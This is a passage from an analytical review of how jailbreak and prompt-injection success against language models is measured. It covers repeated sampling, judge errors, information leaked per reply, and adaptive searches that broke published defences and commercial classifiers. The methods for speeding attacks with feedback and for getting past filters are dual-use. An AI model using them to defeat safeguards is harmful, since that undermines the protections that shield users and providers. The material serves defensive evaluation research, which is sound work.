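Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. The largest error was six points, with a forecast of 82.5% and a true rate of 88.6%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to underestimate the risk. The underestimation would make sense if Biroli is right that a Beta distribution contains too many extremely hard goals.

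A tester with a limited number of attempts should spread them over many goals, because α describes differences between goals. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 goals. They also released the method as a software package that takes the number of successes per goal and returns a forecast with a confidence interval.

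### Why the first attempt is a poor guide

The ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini depended on the number of attempts, N. One attack used a language model trained to write suffixes for harmful requests, and the other used the random text changes from Best-of-N. The parameters that Feng and colleagues fitted imply single-attempt success rates of about 27% for the trained attacker and 15% for the random changes. By 15 attempts the random changes had overtaken the trained attacker, and at 1,000 they reached 93% of goals, compared with 75% for the trained attacker. Repetition helped the trained attacker less because it was very good at some goals and nearly useless at others, which is reflected in its lower α (0.16, compared with 0.37 for the random changes).

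Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks reversed when both were given the same limit on replies. On Vicuna, a small open model, an attack based on nested fiction succeeded on 32% of goals with one reply per goal. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64%, but it could use up to 25 replies per goal. When both could use at most five, the fiction attack succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The second comparison isn't perfectly fair either, because the researchers had to cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, and each of its attempts builds on earlier ones.

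The ranking of two defences can also reverse when failures are counted per goal instead of per attempt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, attacked the open model Gemma-2-9B with 100 attempts at each of 100 goals. The defence that stopped 99.8% of individual attempts failed at least once on 12 goals, while the one that stopped 95.6% failed at least once on 10.

This is because the first defence's failures, about 20 in 10,000 attempts (0.2%), were scattered over 12 goals, while the second's, about 440 in 10,000 (4.4%), were concentrated on 10. If every goal had been equally hard, the formula for repeated attempts would have predicted 18 goals lost with the first defence and 99 with the second. The difference between 12 and 10 goals is too small to show that the second defence is better, but it is enough to show that the share of attempts stopped can be very misleading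 about the number of goals lost.

### What the formulas assume

All of these calculations require attempts that are truly separate. Zhang and colleagues found that some of theirs were not, because one attack sent the same text each time to a target running at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Its hundred attempts per goal were essentially one attempt copied a hundred times. The fault was hard to see because each stored reply looked genuine. They repeated the whole experiment at temperature 1 and now recommend counting the distinct replies. A low count is only a warning, because a filter that blocks every attempt may correctly return the same refusal each time.

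Treating copied attempts as independent can greatly overstate an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker with 100 independent attempts will almost certainly succeed, but the chance stays at 30% if all 100 are copies.

Attempts may also be partly correlated. An attacker can prepare several wordings of a prompt and request several replies to each, as Biroli did in his main experiments. Replies to the same wording share its strengths and weaknesses. He found that another reply to an old wording at first helps the attacker as much as a first reply to a new one, but returns diminish after a certain number of replies.

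The design of the safeguard also affects how failures add up. In the defence that stopped 99.8% of attempts in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the target model assesses each request before answering it. This assessment is part of the model's random output, so each new attempt gives the attacker another chance of a favourable one. A separate filter with no randomness always returns the same verdict on the same text, so repeating a blocked message achieves nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend separating the screening from the answering, though they did not measure how much this would delay responses or how many harmless requests would be refused.

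The chance that an attempt succeeds, p, can also change over time. It falls if the company suspends the account or blocks the method after the first few hundred failed attempts, and it rises if the attacker learns from the model's replies. The law for repeated sampling leaves out both effects.

Some goals may have p = 0 because, for example, a filter blocks every version of the message that this attack can produce. A Beta distribution doesn't allow for such goals, so its forecast always approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of the goals is unreachable:

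ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)).

With π = 10% and the values from the worked example, ASR@1000 would be about 80% instead of 89%, and ASR would stay at or below 90% however many attempts the attacker made. Estimating π from a short test is hard because, after 100 failures, a goal with p = 0 looks the same as one with p = 0.01%, although an attacker with 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of achieving the second goal.

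Finally, each fitted curve describes one combination of attack, model, judge and goals. Across their twelve combinations, Feng and colleagues obtained values of α from 0.15 to 1.44. For random text changes on Llama-3.1-8B, α was 0.81 with one judge and 0.54 with the other. In statistical tests, the Beta distribution was compatible with the counts in nine of the twelve cases, marginal in one and failed in two. Fitting the curve to a random half of the goals raised the average error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, so a forecast can extend to similar goals. Their experiments give no reason to expect it to extend to another attack, and a real attacker may choose one that the tester never tried.

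### Judge errors add up too

A judge that examines a thousand replies has a thousand chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly counts a share f of failed attempts as successes, and these errors are independent, the probability of at least one false success in K failed attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes (f = 1%), a test with 50 attempts per goal would count 39.5% of goals as reached even if the attacker had reached none. At f = 0.5%, the chance of at least one false success in 1,000 failed attempts is 99.3%. A judge with that error rate may be adequate for a test with one attempt per goal, but with 1,000 attempts per goal it would make almost any system appear to fail on nearly every goal.

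In practice, judges can be much worse than this. Biroli had two automated judges examine the same replies, and one flagged 4.4% as harmful while the other flagged 0.3%. In a blind check, a person agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. The first judge therefore wrongly flagged nearly 4% of all replies. If errors at that rate were independent, about 98% of goals would show a false success within 100 attempts.

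Such errors also distort the shape of the curve. Even a goal with p = 0 has a measured success rate of f, and this artificial minimum means that measured failures will eventually fall exponentially, as in the law of Halder and colleagues. This may have contributed to a difference in Biroli's results for one model, where the exponential drop began at around 100 attempts with the lenient judge but had not begun by 10,000 with the strict one. His main conclusions held with both judges. With the strict judge, his forecasts up to 10,000 attempts were as accurate as with the lenient one and still beat those from the Beta distribution.

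False successes matter most for the goals that determine the end of the curve. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper about generating solutions to mathematical problems, derives the share of false results among those that a checker accepts. For a judge that recognises every real success, it is

(1 − p) × f / [p + (1 − p) × f].

If 0.5% of failed attempts are wrongly scored as successes, about 4% of the apparent successes are false for a goal with a true success rate of 10% per attempt, but 83% are false for a goal with a rate of 0.1%. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions, the share of false ones was higher for problems that had needed more samples. By the same reasoning, a single success after 800 failures deserves more suspicion than one on the second attempt.

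Judge errors explain only part of the gain from repeated sampling. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) estimated how often its judge was wrong by checking the most doubtful cases, where the judge had marked only one of many replies as harmful. The corrected success rates were lower, in some settings by a lot, but repeated sampling still succeeded much more often than sampling a single reply. Most successful runs contained several harmful replies, so one mistake by the judge rarely decided the result.

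Both effects also appear in the test where Nguyen and colleagues sent each unaltered request 100 times. The judge that looks for refusal phrases counted every goal as reached. The trained classifier counted 80%, roughly twice the researcher's own estimate. But the researcher also found many successes that testing only one reply per request had missed.

### Success in every attempt

ASR@N counts a goal as reached if at least one of N attempts succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes a stricter measure that counts a jailbreak only if it succeeds in all k evaluations. If the evaluations are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k succeed is p^k. A jailbreak with p = 50% has a 99.9% chance of working at least once in ten tries and a 0.1% chance of working all ten times.

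The right measure depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who wants a single dangerous answer can ignore 999 refusals if the next attempt works, but selling a jailbreak or getting a model to cooperate through a long series of steps requires a jailbreak that works nearly every time.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. When they raised k from 1 to 10, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. The test set had only ten requests, so changing one result moved a rate by ten percentage points.

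The experiments measured the judge's consistency more than the target's. With the judge's temperature set to zero, the success rate was the same at k = 10 as at k = 1, so the decline at higher temperatures came entirely from random changes in the judge's verdicts. For one attack, the share of requests that passed all ten evaluations was 86% at a judge temperature of zero and 32% at a temperature of one.

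Requiring ten identical verdicts removes successes that depended on a lucky verdict, but not those caused by a judge's consistent mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a study of how to choose among many generated answers, found that an answer that fools a judge once tends to fool it again, and tends to fool other judges too. Ten verdicts on one reply therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent checks would, and a judge at temperature zero can be wrong ten times in a row.

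## What an attacker learns from each reply

Suppose a thief wants to open a lock with a four-digit code. If the lock only opens or stays shut, the thief may have to try all 10,000 codes. A badly designed lock might also display how many digits are right before the first wrong one. The thief could then find the code one digit at a time, with at most ten tries for each digit and 40 in total. The first try is no more likely to succeed than before, but a failed try now helps the thief choose the next one.

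Iterative attackers rely on this kind of help, which the formulas for repeated sampling leave out. How much help they get depends on what each reply reveals.

### Measuring a reply in bits

Information theory measures how much a reply reveals in bits. A reply that leaves half of the equally likely possibilities carries one bit, and a reply that leaves a quarter of them carries two. In general, a reply with probability q carries log₂(1/q) bits. The first try on the lock with the display has five possible results.

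| Digits right, from the left | Probability | Codes still possible | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9,000 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 9% | 900 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 90 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 0.09% | 9 | 10.12 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1 | 13.29 |

These average 0.52 bits when weighted by their probabilities. Without the display, the first try almost always fails and rules out a single code, which gives the thief 0.00014 bits. A rare success gives 13.29 bits, but including it raises the average to only about 0.0015 bits. On average, the thief learns about 350 times as much from the first try when the lock has the display.

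This average is called mutual information. Let T be what the attacker wants to know and Z the reply. The uncertainty about T, its entropy, is

H(T) = Σ p(t) × log₂(1/p(t)),

which is 13.29 bits for the code. The mutual information is the average amount by which the reply reduces this uncertainty:

I(Z;T) = H(T) − H(T|Z),

where H(T|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attacker has seen Z. It is zero if the reply has nothing to do with T, and it can never exceed H(T), because nobody can learn more about T than there is to know.

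A yes/no reply carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely. A four-digit lock also gives a yes/no reply, but the answer is nearly always no, so each guess reveals much less than a bit. A thief who could ask "is the code above 5,000?" and keep halving the range would need only 14 questions. Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, simulated this kind of search against a company's AI assistant. Their attacker recovered an n-bit secret, such as an access key, with about n yes/no questions and a success rate above 99%. More generally, they estimate that a secret with entropy H(S) takes about H(S)/b queries if each reply leaks b bits on average. A free-text reply can leak far more than one bit. In another simulation, their attacker reconstructed a 500-word confidential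 report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns.

### A proposed law for the number of queries

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a single law for attacks on language models. They claim that an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries. If ε is 1%, log₂(1/ε) is 6.64, so an attacker would need at least 66 queries when each reply leaks 0.1 bits and 664 when each leaks 0.01 bits.

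The researchers tested this on seven models: GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. The attacks had three aims. The first was to extract the system prompt, the developer's hidden instruction to the model. The second was an ordinary jailbreak. The third, called relearning, was to use an article's title to recover its text from a model that the researchers had trained to forget it.

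For each aim, the attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with the model's written reasoning, the answer with token probabilities (which the researchers call logits), or the answer with both. Two of the three attack methods, GCG and PAIR, were iterative. In PAIR, an attacking model reads the target's refusal and rewrites the request. The third method paraphrased the request repeatedly without using the replies. All searches stopped at 2,000 queries.

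To estimate I(Z;T), Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small language model to detect the relationship between what the attacker saw and whether the attack had succeeded. They used three estimation methods, each designed to give a lower bound, and kept the highest result.

They then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leakage, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of −1 means doubling the leakage halves the number of queries. For the iterative attacks, the average slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03. For the paraphrasing attack, it was between −0.32 and 0.26. In the summary figures, an attacker who saw only answers needed about a thousand queries. With token probabilities, the number fell to about a hundred, and with the full reasoning, to a few dozen.

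The flat slopes of the paraphrasing attack are a useful control but a weak test of the law, because the attack never looks at token probabilities and so revealing them could not have made it faster. Searches also stopped at 2,000 queries, so it is unknown how long the slowest would have taken. For jailbreaks, the judge was OpenAI's moderation service, and a reply counted as a success if the service flagged it in any harmful category. As with repeated sampling, a judge that examines up to 2,000 replies per goal has many chances to mistake a failure for a success and end the search.

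### An error in the proof

A simple case shows that the claimed minimum is wrong. Suppose T is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the reply is an exact copy of T. The reply carries one bit, and the attacker knows T for certain after one query. But the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries at ε = 1% and 19.9 at ε = one in a million.

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains. For a target with two equally likely values, it gives

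h(ε) ≥ 1 − N × I,

where h(ε) = ε × log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) × log₂(1/(1 − ε)) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. At ε = 1%, h(ε) is 0.08, so the attacker needs at least 0.92/I queries. Kaneko and Baldwin observe that h(ε) is smaller than log₂(1/ε) and conclude that N × I must be at least log₂(1/ε). But replacing h(ε) with this larger number only gives N × I ≥ 1 − log₂(1/ε). At ε = 1% the right-hand side is −5.6, so the inequality holds for any number of queries, including none. Kaneko and Baldwin kept this step in the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference, and *Spore* (2026), a paper on extracting private data from models, repeats the bound.

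The law looks more plausible when replies are noisy, because an attacker must then ask more often to be more certain. If each reply is right 60% of the time, it carries 0.029 bits of mutual information, so the formula gives a minimum of 229 queries at ε = 1%. But an attacker who asks until one answer has come up 12 more times than the other needs only 59 queries on average and gets the wrong answer in 0.8% of cases. Kaneko and Baldwin's second theorem concerns this kind of strategy, and they use it to argue that an attacker can match their minimum but not beat it. In the proof, they confuse mutual information with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly an average reply favours the right answer over the wrong one. In this example the divergence is 0.117 bits, four times the mutual information.

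A different formula in the same paper does hold up. If the target is one of K equally likely possibilities, the attacker needs at least

N ≥ [ (1 − ε) × log₂K − 1 ] / I

queries. For a 128-bit key and yes/no replies, which carry at most one bit each, this gives a minimum of 126 queries at ε = 1%. No attacker can get below that number by asking cleverer questions. With only two possibilities the right-hand side is negative, so the formula sets no minimum for a yes/no target.

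For an iterative attacker, I has to be the most information that any reply could carry at any stage of the attack, because later replies can carry more than the first. For the lock with the display, dividing the code's 13.29 bits by the 0.52 bits in the first reply gives an estimate of about 25 tries, but the thief needs only 19 on average. As the thief rules out digits, the replies split the remaining possibilities more evenly, so the average reply over the whole search carries 0.70 bits.

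The minimum can also be far below the number of tries an attacker needs. For the ordinary lock, the formula gives 13 tries at ε = 1%, because a yes/no reply can carry up to one bit. The thief needs 9,900 tries for a 99% chance of opening the lock.

The measured inverse relationship doesn't depend on the proof. It still accurately describes how two search methods performed on seven models, and it is evidence that attackers benefit from extra disclosure. A developer cannot use it to determine how many queries a better method would need.

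### Finding a working input is a different problem

Kaneko and Baldwin treat an attack as an attempt to infer something hidden, T. This fits the theft of a system prompt, where the attacker wants one particular text, but it fits jailbreaks poorly. In a jailbreak, T is whether the model's reply counts as a success, so an attacker who reads a refusal knows T but still has no jailbreak.

Suppose one jailbreak works 99% of the time and another works 1% of the time, and the attacker can always see whether an attempt worked. In both cases the result carries 0.08 bits, because the attacker could nearly always have predicted it. The formula therefore gives the same minimum of about 82 queries for both at ε = 1%, but the first jailbreak actually needs one attempt and the second needs 459.

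Under repeated sampling, an attacker who learns nothing useful from failures needs a number of attempts that grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated failure rate. With the second jailbreak, cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% doubles the number of attempts, from 459 to 917. This also contradicts another of Kaneko and Baldwin's claims, that an attacker who learns almost nothing needs roughly 1/ε queries and that even a small leak reduces this to log(1/ε).

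A jailbreaker also has many possible solutions, like a thief facing an ordinary lock that opens with any of 100 codes scattered at random among 10,000. Identifying all 100 would take about 800 bits of information, and so at least 800 yes/no replies. Finding one takes about 99 tries on average. That number depends on how common the working codes are, and the thief can open the lock while knowing almost none of the others.

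Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, studied this distinction in image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes the classifier give a chosen label whenever an image contains a certain trigger. An inspector can expose the flaw with any trigger that works often enough, not just the original. If a share ρ of the candidate triggers work, an inspector who picks candidates at random needs to test about ln(2/δ)/ρ of them to keep the chance of failure below δ, provided each test is thorough enough. With ρ = 1% and δ = 1%, that is about 530 candidates.

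Their main result is that the information in a first reply does not determine how long the search will take. They built two families of classifiers, "fast" and "slow". The inspector knows every classifier in the family but not which one they are inspecting. The same triggers work in both families, and each query has the same label probabilities in both, so a first reply carries equal information. In the fast family, successive replies complement each other, as the answers do when a thief keeps halving the range of codes. In the slow family, a reply may rule out only one classifier. The table gives the number of queries that the best strategy needs in the worst case.

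| Possible classifiers | Fast family | Slow family | Either family, if the inspector sees only success or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,536 | 10 | 511 | 1,535 |

Hwang and Seok confirmed the fast and slow figures in the first three rows with trained classifiers, and the last row follows from their formulas. The last column matters most for safeguards. Every label that helped the inspector came from a failed trigger, but the labels differed from one failure to another. Once the inspector could no longer tell the failures apart, the fast family lost its advantage. These are artificial families of image classifiers, so the figures don't apply to chat services, but a service that refuses in several distinguishable ways may give attackers the same kind of help.

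### What services reveal, and what hiding it costs

An attacker who sees token probabilities needs only one query to notice that a new wording has lowered the chance of a refusal from 99% to 90%. An attacker who sees only text could send each wording 22 times, and would then have a 90% chance of getting at least one answer with the new wording and a 20% chance with the old one. In Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, GCG had to estimate probabilities from sampled replies in this way whenever the service did not provide them. Attacks on other classifiers are also generally stronger when they use scores than when they see only the final label, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026).

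Programmers have good reasons to want these numbers. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from Kaneko and Baldwin's university, MBZUAI, mentions convenience and diagnostics. For example, a programmer might use the numbers to find low-confidence answers, and would lose that check if the company removed the numbers.

A model's written reasoning can show an attacker which part of a request caused the refusal. It also lets honest users see how the model reached an answer and spot mistakes in its steps. Companies can't always hide this reasoning, because any user can ask a model to think step by step. Kaneko and Baldwin obtained the reasoning of GPT-4o-mini and the OLMo models this way.

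Even a refusal can help an attacker. PAIR gives the text of the refusal to the attacking model, so if the refusal includes reasons, that model can try to work around them. The same reasons also help a nurse whose question about a drug overdose has triggered a filter by mistake. With a vague refusal, the nurse can't tell whether to add context, rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

A service with several safeguards may also reveal which one blocked a message. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which a low-compute check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. If such a service used a different error message for each stage, an attacker could tell when a new wording had got past the first, even though the message was still blocked. A single error message would remove that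 clue, but customers would find it harder to work out why their harmless requests fail. Differences in response time might still reveal the stage, and MBZUAI notes that measures based on the text alone do not capture such leaks.

Replies that are less random also leak less. When Kaneko and Baldwin lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, or restricted the model to its more probable tokens, the estimated leakage fell and attacks took more queries. MBZUAI acknowledges that these changes make answers more repetitive and sometimes dull.

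Some defences give the attacker misleading feedback rather than less feedback. *D-Judge* (2026) describes a program that rewrites the model's replies, keeping their meaning, so that an attacker's automated judge wrongly scores how close an attempt came to succeeding. Against the strongest attack in the paper's main evaluation, the program cut the success rate from 72.2% to 17.0%, even though the attacker's judge had been told that replies might have been rewritten. Many such attacks stop once their judge gives the top score. When the attacker continued past that point, the program still cut the success rate from 73.0% to 30.8%. These results suggest that feedback accounts for much of this attack's success, but they don't show how the defence would perform against people who read the replies themselves.

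*Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) proposes giving suspected attackers a harmless decoy that looks like a successful jailbreak, so that they stop searching. Doing this in every reply would disrupt ordinary users, so the system first tries to detect who is attacking. Its mistakes could be worse for honest users than a refusal, because a researcher wrongly taken for an attacker might rely on the convincing but useless answer.

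The MBZUAI article proposes treating disclosure as a budget, in which a company that reveals I bits per query and allows N queries an hour limits the attacker's progress to N × I bits an hour. This limit is reasonable for a secret such as a key, as long as I is the most that any reply can leak. It isn't guaranteed to hold for jailbreaks, because the attacker needs only one of many working inputs and may find it without learning much.

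Reducing each reply to a bare verdict does not stop a determined search either. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports universal jailbreaks against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI, found using one bit per query (whether the classifier had flagged the input). The attack on each system took 660,000 to 800,000 queries and cost a few hundred dollars, using accounts exempt from bans. Hiding information can therefore make an attack much longer, but the protection this gives depends on whether the company notices and stops an account that sends so many queries.

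## How search effort changes measured robustness

Researchers who propose a new defence usually test it against a fixed list of known attacks, few of which tend to succeed. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with iterative attacks had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Here, more effort can mean more attempts, better feedback, more knowledge of the defence or more skill. The experiments below vary one or more of these, and the results often depend on which.

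### A fixed list and a search against the same defence

Two of the 12 defences only change the text that the model receives. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks, such as handling email, travel bookings and bank payments, in which some of the text an agent reads contains an injection. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the researchers' search program succeeded over 95% of the time against both defences. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 96%.

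| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Changes the prompt | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Changes the prompt | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Changes the prompt | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
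| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters the input | Search | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters the input | Search | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Filters the input | Search | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the input | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hides a test in the prompt | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | Search | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

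The table can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test where they could, so the goals differ from row to row, and they chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence. But they checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the high rates.

Switching from a fixed list to a search changes several things at once. The search program makes more attempts, gets feedback on each one and tailors its text to the task. Against the four filters, it also received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider attacking a commercial service may not get.

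The MELON result comes closer to isolating one kind of effort. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. A search program given no information about this method succeeded 76% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave it the full method and its code, the rate rose to 95%. Search alone therefore defeated the defence in most cases, and knowing the design removed most of the remaining failures. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of attacker "iterative-adaptive" and the second "defense-adaptive".

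### Five hundred people and one program

Nasr and colleagues also compared their search program with the participants in their competition on a selected subset of scenarios and defences. The participants succeeded in all of these cases, the program in 69%, and a static attack in none. The participants had only limited information and feedback from the system.

However, the 100% figure comes from a competition with more than 500 participants, in which a scenario counted as broken if anyone broke it. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one of them would break it 99.3% of the time. The comparison shows that the crowd found weaknesses the program missed, but not that a typical participant was better than the program or that the crowd was better for the same money.

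The number of successful attacks is even harder to interpret, because it depends on how many people tried each challenge and how long they kept going after the first success, as well as on the strength of the defense. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON, but these totals alone don't establish that MELON was the strongest of the three.

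### Whether a defence can fail, and at what cost

Nasr and colleagues aimed to find out whether a defence works, and explicitly did not study how hard it is to break. They assume an attacker who has a large amount of computation and knows the system's design, which is a standard assumption in security research. In their view, a defence that fails after a cluster of graphics processors has run for a day does not offer the kind of protection that cryptography does.

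It makes sense to test defences by searching for attacks, because a defence that stops one particular attack may still let a reworded version through, and once one attacker's search succeeds, others can copy the result. A single effective attack is also enough to refute a paper's claim that a method makes models robust.

A company deciding whether to use one of these defences also needs to know how much a working attack would cost. Suppose one defence raises that cost from ten cents to $1,000, while another leaves it at ten cents. An attacker with an unlimited budget would break both, so the table would show a success rate above 90% for each. The first could still protect a service whose attackers expect to earn $50 from each success, provided that they can't reuse a working attack. Nasr and colleagues concede part of this when they call filters a useful but limited component of a defence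 because they can block unsophisticated attackers. They also suggest that future research examine how efficiently attackers can achieve the same results.

Their results are therefore strong evidence against the original claims of near-zero risk, but much weaker evidence about how often criminals would succeed against a deployed product, where each attempt may cost money or expose the attacker's account.

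### One message or a whole conversation

The network company Cisco ran a much larger comparison on commercial models, reported in *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026). The researchers sent 2,006 single messages to each of 15 closed models, 30,090 in all. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations. In these attacks, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. The table gives the results for nine of the models.

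| Model | Success rate, single messages | Success rate, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

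Most of these models have a far higher multi-turn rate than single-message rate, about nine times as high for GPT-5.4. But for Amazon's three Nova models, the multi-turn rate is less than half the single-message rate. Nova 2 Lite looks worse than Gemini 3 Pro in the first column but has the lowest rate of all 15 models in the second.

Extra effort can't explain those falls. An attacker who is allowed to send more messages can always stop after the first, so with the same goals and the same opening messages, the share of goals reached can't fall. Something else must have differed between the two tests. Conley and Chang drew the single messages from a collection that deliberately included many with high success rates, and some of those techniques may have suited the Nova models particularly well. They don't describe matching the goals or numbers of tries between the two tests, and they call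 their design comparative rather than causal. Differences between the tests may also have contributed to the rises. Some of GPT-5.4's increase probably comes from the attacker's ability to continue after a refusal, but how much can't be worked out from the two percentages.

Measured robustness also depends on whether successes are counted per attack or per conversation. The multi-turn rates are shares of attacks, and conversations averaged about 4.8 attacks each. If that average holds for Claude Opus 4.5, its rate of 11.16% could mean that anywhere from 11% to 54% of its conversations contained a success, depending on how much the successes clustered in the same conversations.

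The two Grok rows are easier to interpret because they concern the same model in the same test. Turning on its reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, halved the multi-turn success rate, a drop of 45 percentage points. For most of the 15 models, that is more than the gap between single messages and conversations. A success rate for "Grok 4.1 Fast" is therefore incomplete without the reasoning setting, which is at least as important to report as the attack.

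An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single-turn ones, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Chang told the same outlet that single-turn scores show how a model performs "in scenarios that attackers don't use". This goes too far, because an attacker who hides an injection in a web page may get only one attempt, and people copy finished jailbreaks from forums. *M2S* (2025) also reports that successful multi-turn jailbreaks often work as well, and sometimes better, when condensed into one message.

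### More tries or better tries

A conversation gives the attacker at least three advantages over a single message. The model has more chances to fail, the attacker can learn from each reply, and the model reads the earlier turns, so its own previous answers can make it more willing to continue. In a scripted conversation, the model's previous answers can still have this effect, but the attacker can't use the replies to choose the next message.

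Older comparisons tend to change more than one factor at once. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that people holding conversations succeeded on over 70% of HarmBench requests against defences that had shown single-digit attack success rates under automated single-turn attacks. The experiment replaced both the program with a person and the single turn with a conversation, so it can't separate the effects of the two changes.

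Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, controlled the conditions more closely. They rebuilt five published multi-turn attacks inside one framework and ran them on the same 159 HarmBench requests. In the first condition, each attack kept its original settings and could use up to 50 interactions with the target. In the second, all five had at most ten interactions and three retries per turn, and could not restart after failing. The researchers also recounted the successes, accepting only those on which three judges agreed. These are the results for GPT-5.

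| Attack | Up to 50 interactions, own judge | At most 10 interactions, own judge | Up to 50 interactions, three judges | At most 10 interactions, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

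The ranking of the attacks changes almost completely between the first and last columns. Chain of Attack drops from first to third, while Crescendo rises from last to second. On the other three models tested, Crescendo ranks first in the last column.

Much of the attacks' original success came from having more tries. XTeaming's success rate on GPT-5 fell 25 percentage points when it could no longer restart with a new strategy, and Chain of Attack's fell 35 when it had less room to backtrack. Crescendo, which escalates gradually along a fixed plan, hardly changed because its success depended very little on interactions beyond the tenth.

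Some evidence also suggests that reacting to the replies helps. Crescendo and XTeaming write each message after reading the conversation so far. The other three attacks plan their messages in advance and mostly use the replies to repair a message that failed. Under the small budget and with three judges, Crescendo and XTeaming took the top two places on all four models. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues replaced Crescendo's method of writing messages with another attack's and kept the rest, Crescendo's success rate fell substantially. They say only that better use of the replies may explain the drop. This caution is reasonable because the methods also differ in their instructions and examples, so Crescendo may simply write better messages.

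The researchers then tested whether an attacker needs a variety of planned strategies. They ran Crescendo's message writer repeatedly with the same strategy, relying on randomness to vary the conversations, and compared it with XTeaming's writer, which received a new strategy for every run. Crescendo's writer reached a high success rate within the first few runs. XTeaming's improved more slowly, but both ended up at a similar level. Repeating one strategy can therefore work as well as using a new one each time, at least for these two attacks.

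Learning from replies may still help, because every one of those runs was an iterative attack. The attacker read each reply before writing the next message, but carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. The formula for repeated attempts can still describe such an attacker if p is the chance that a whole conversation succeeds. Learning within the conversation raises p, and restarting raises N.

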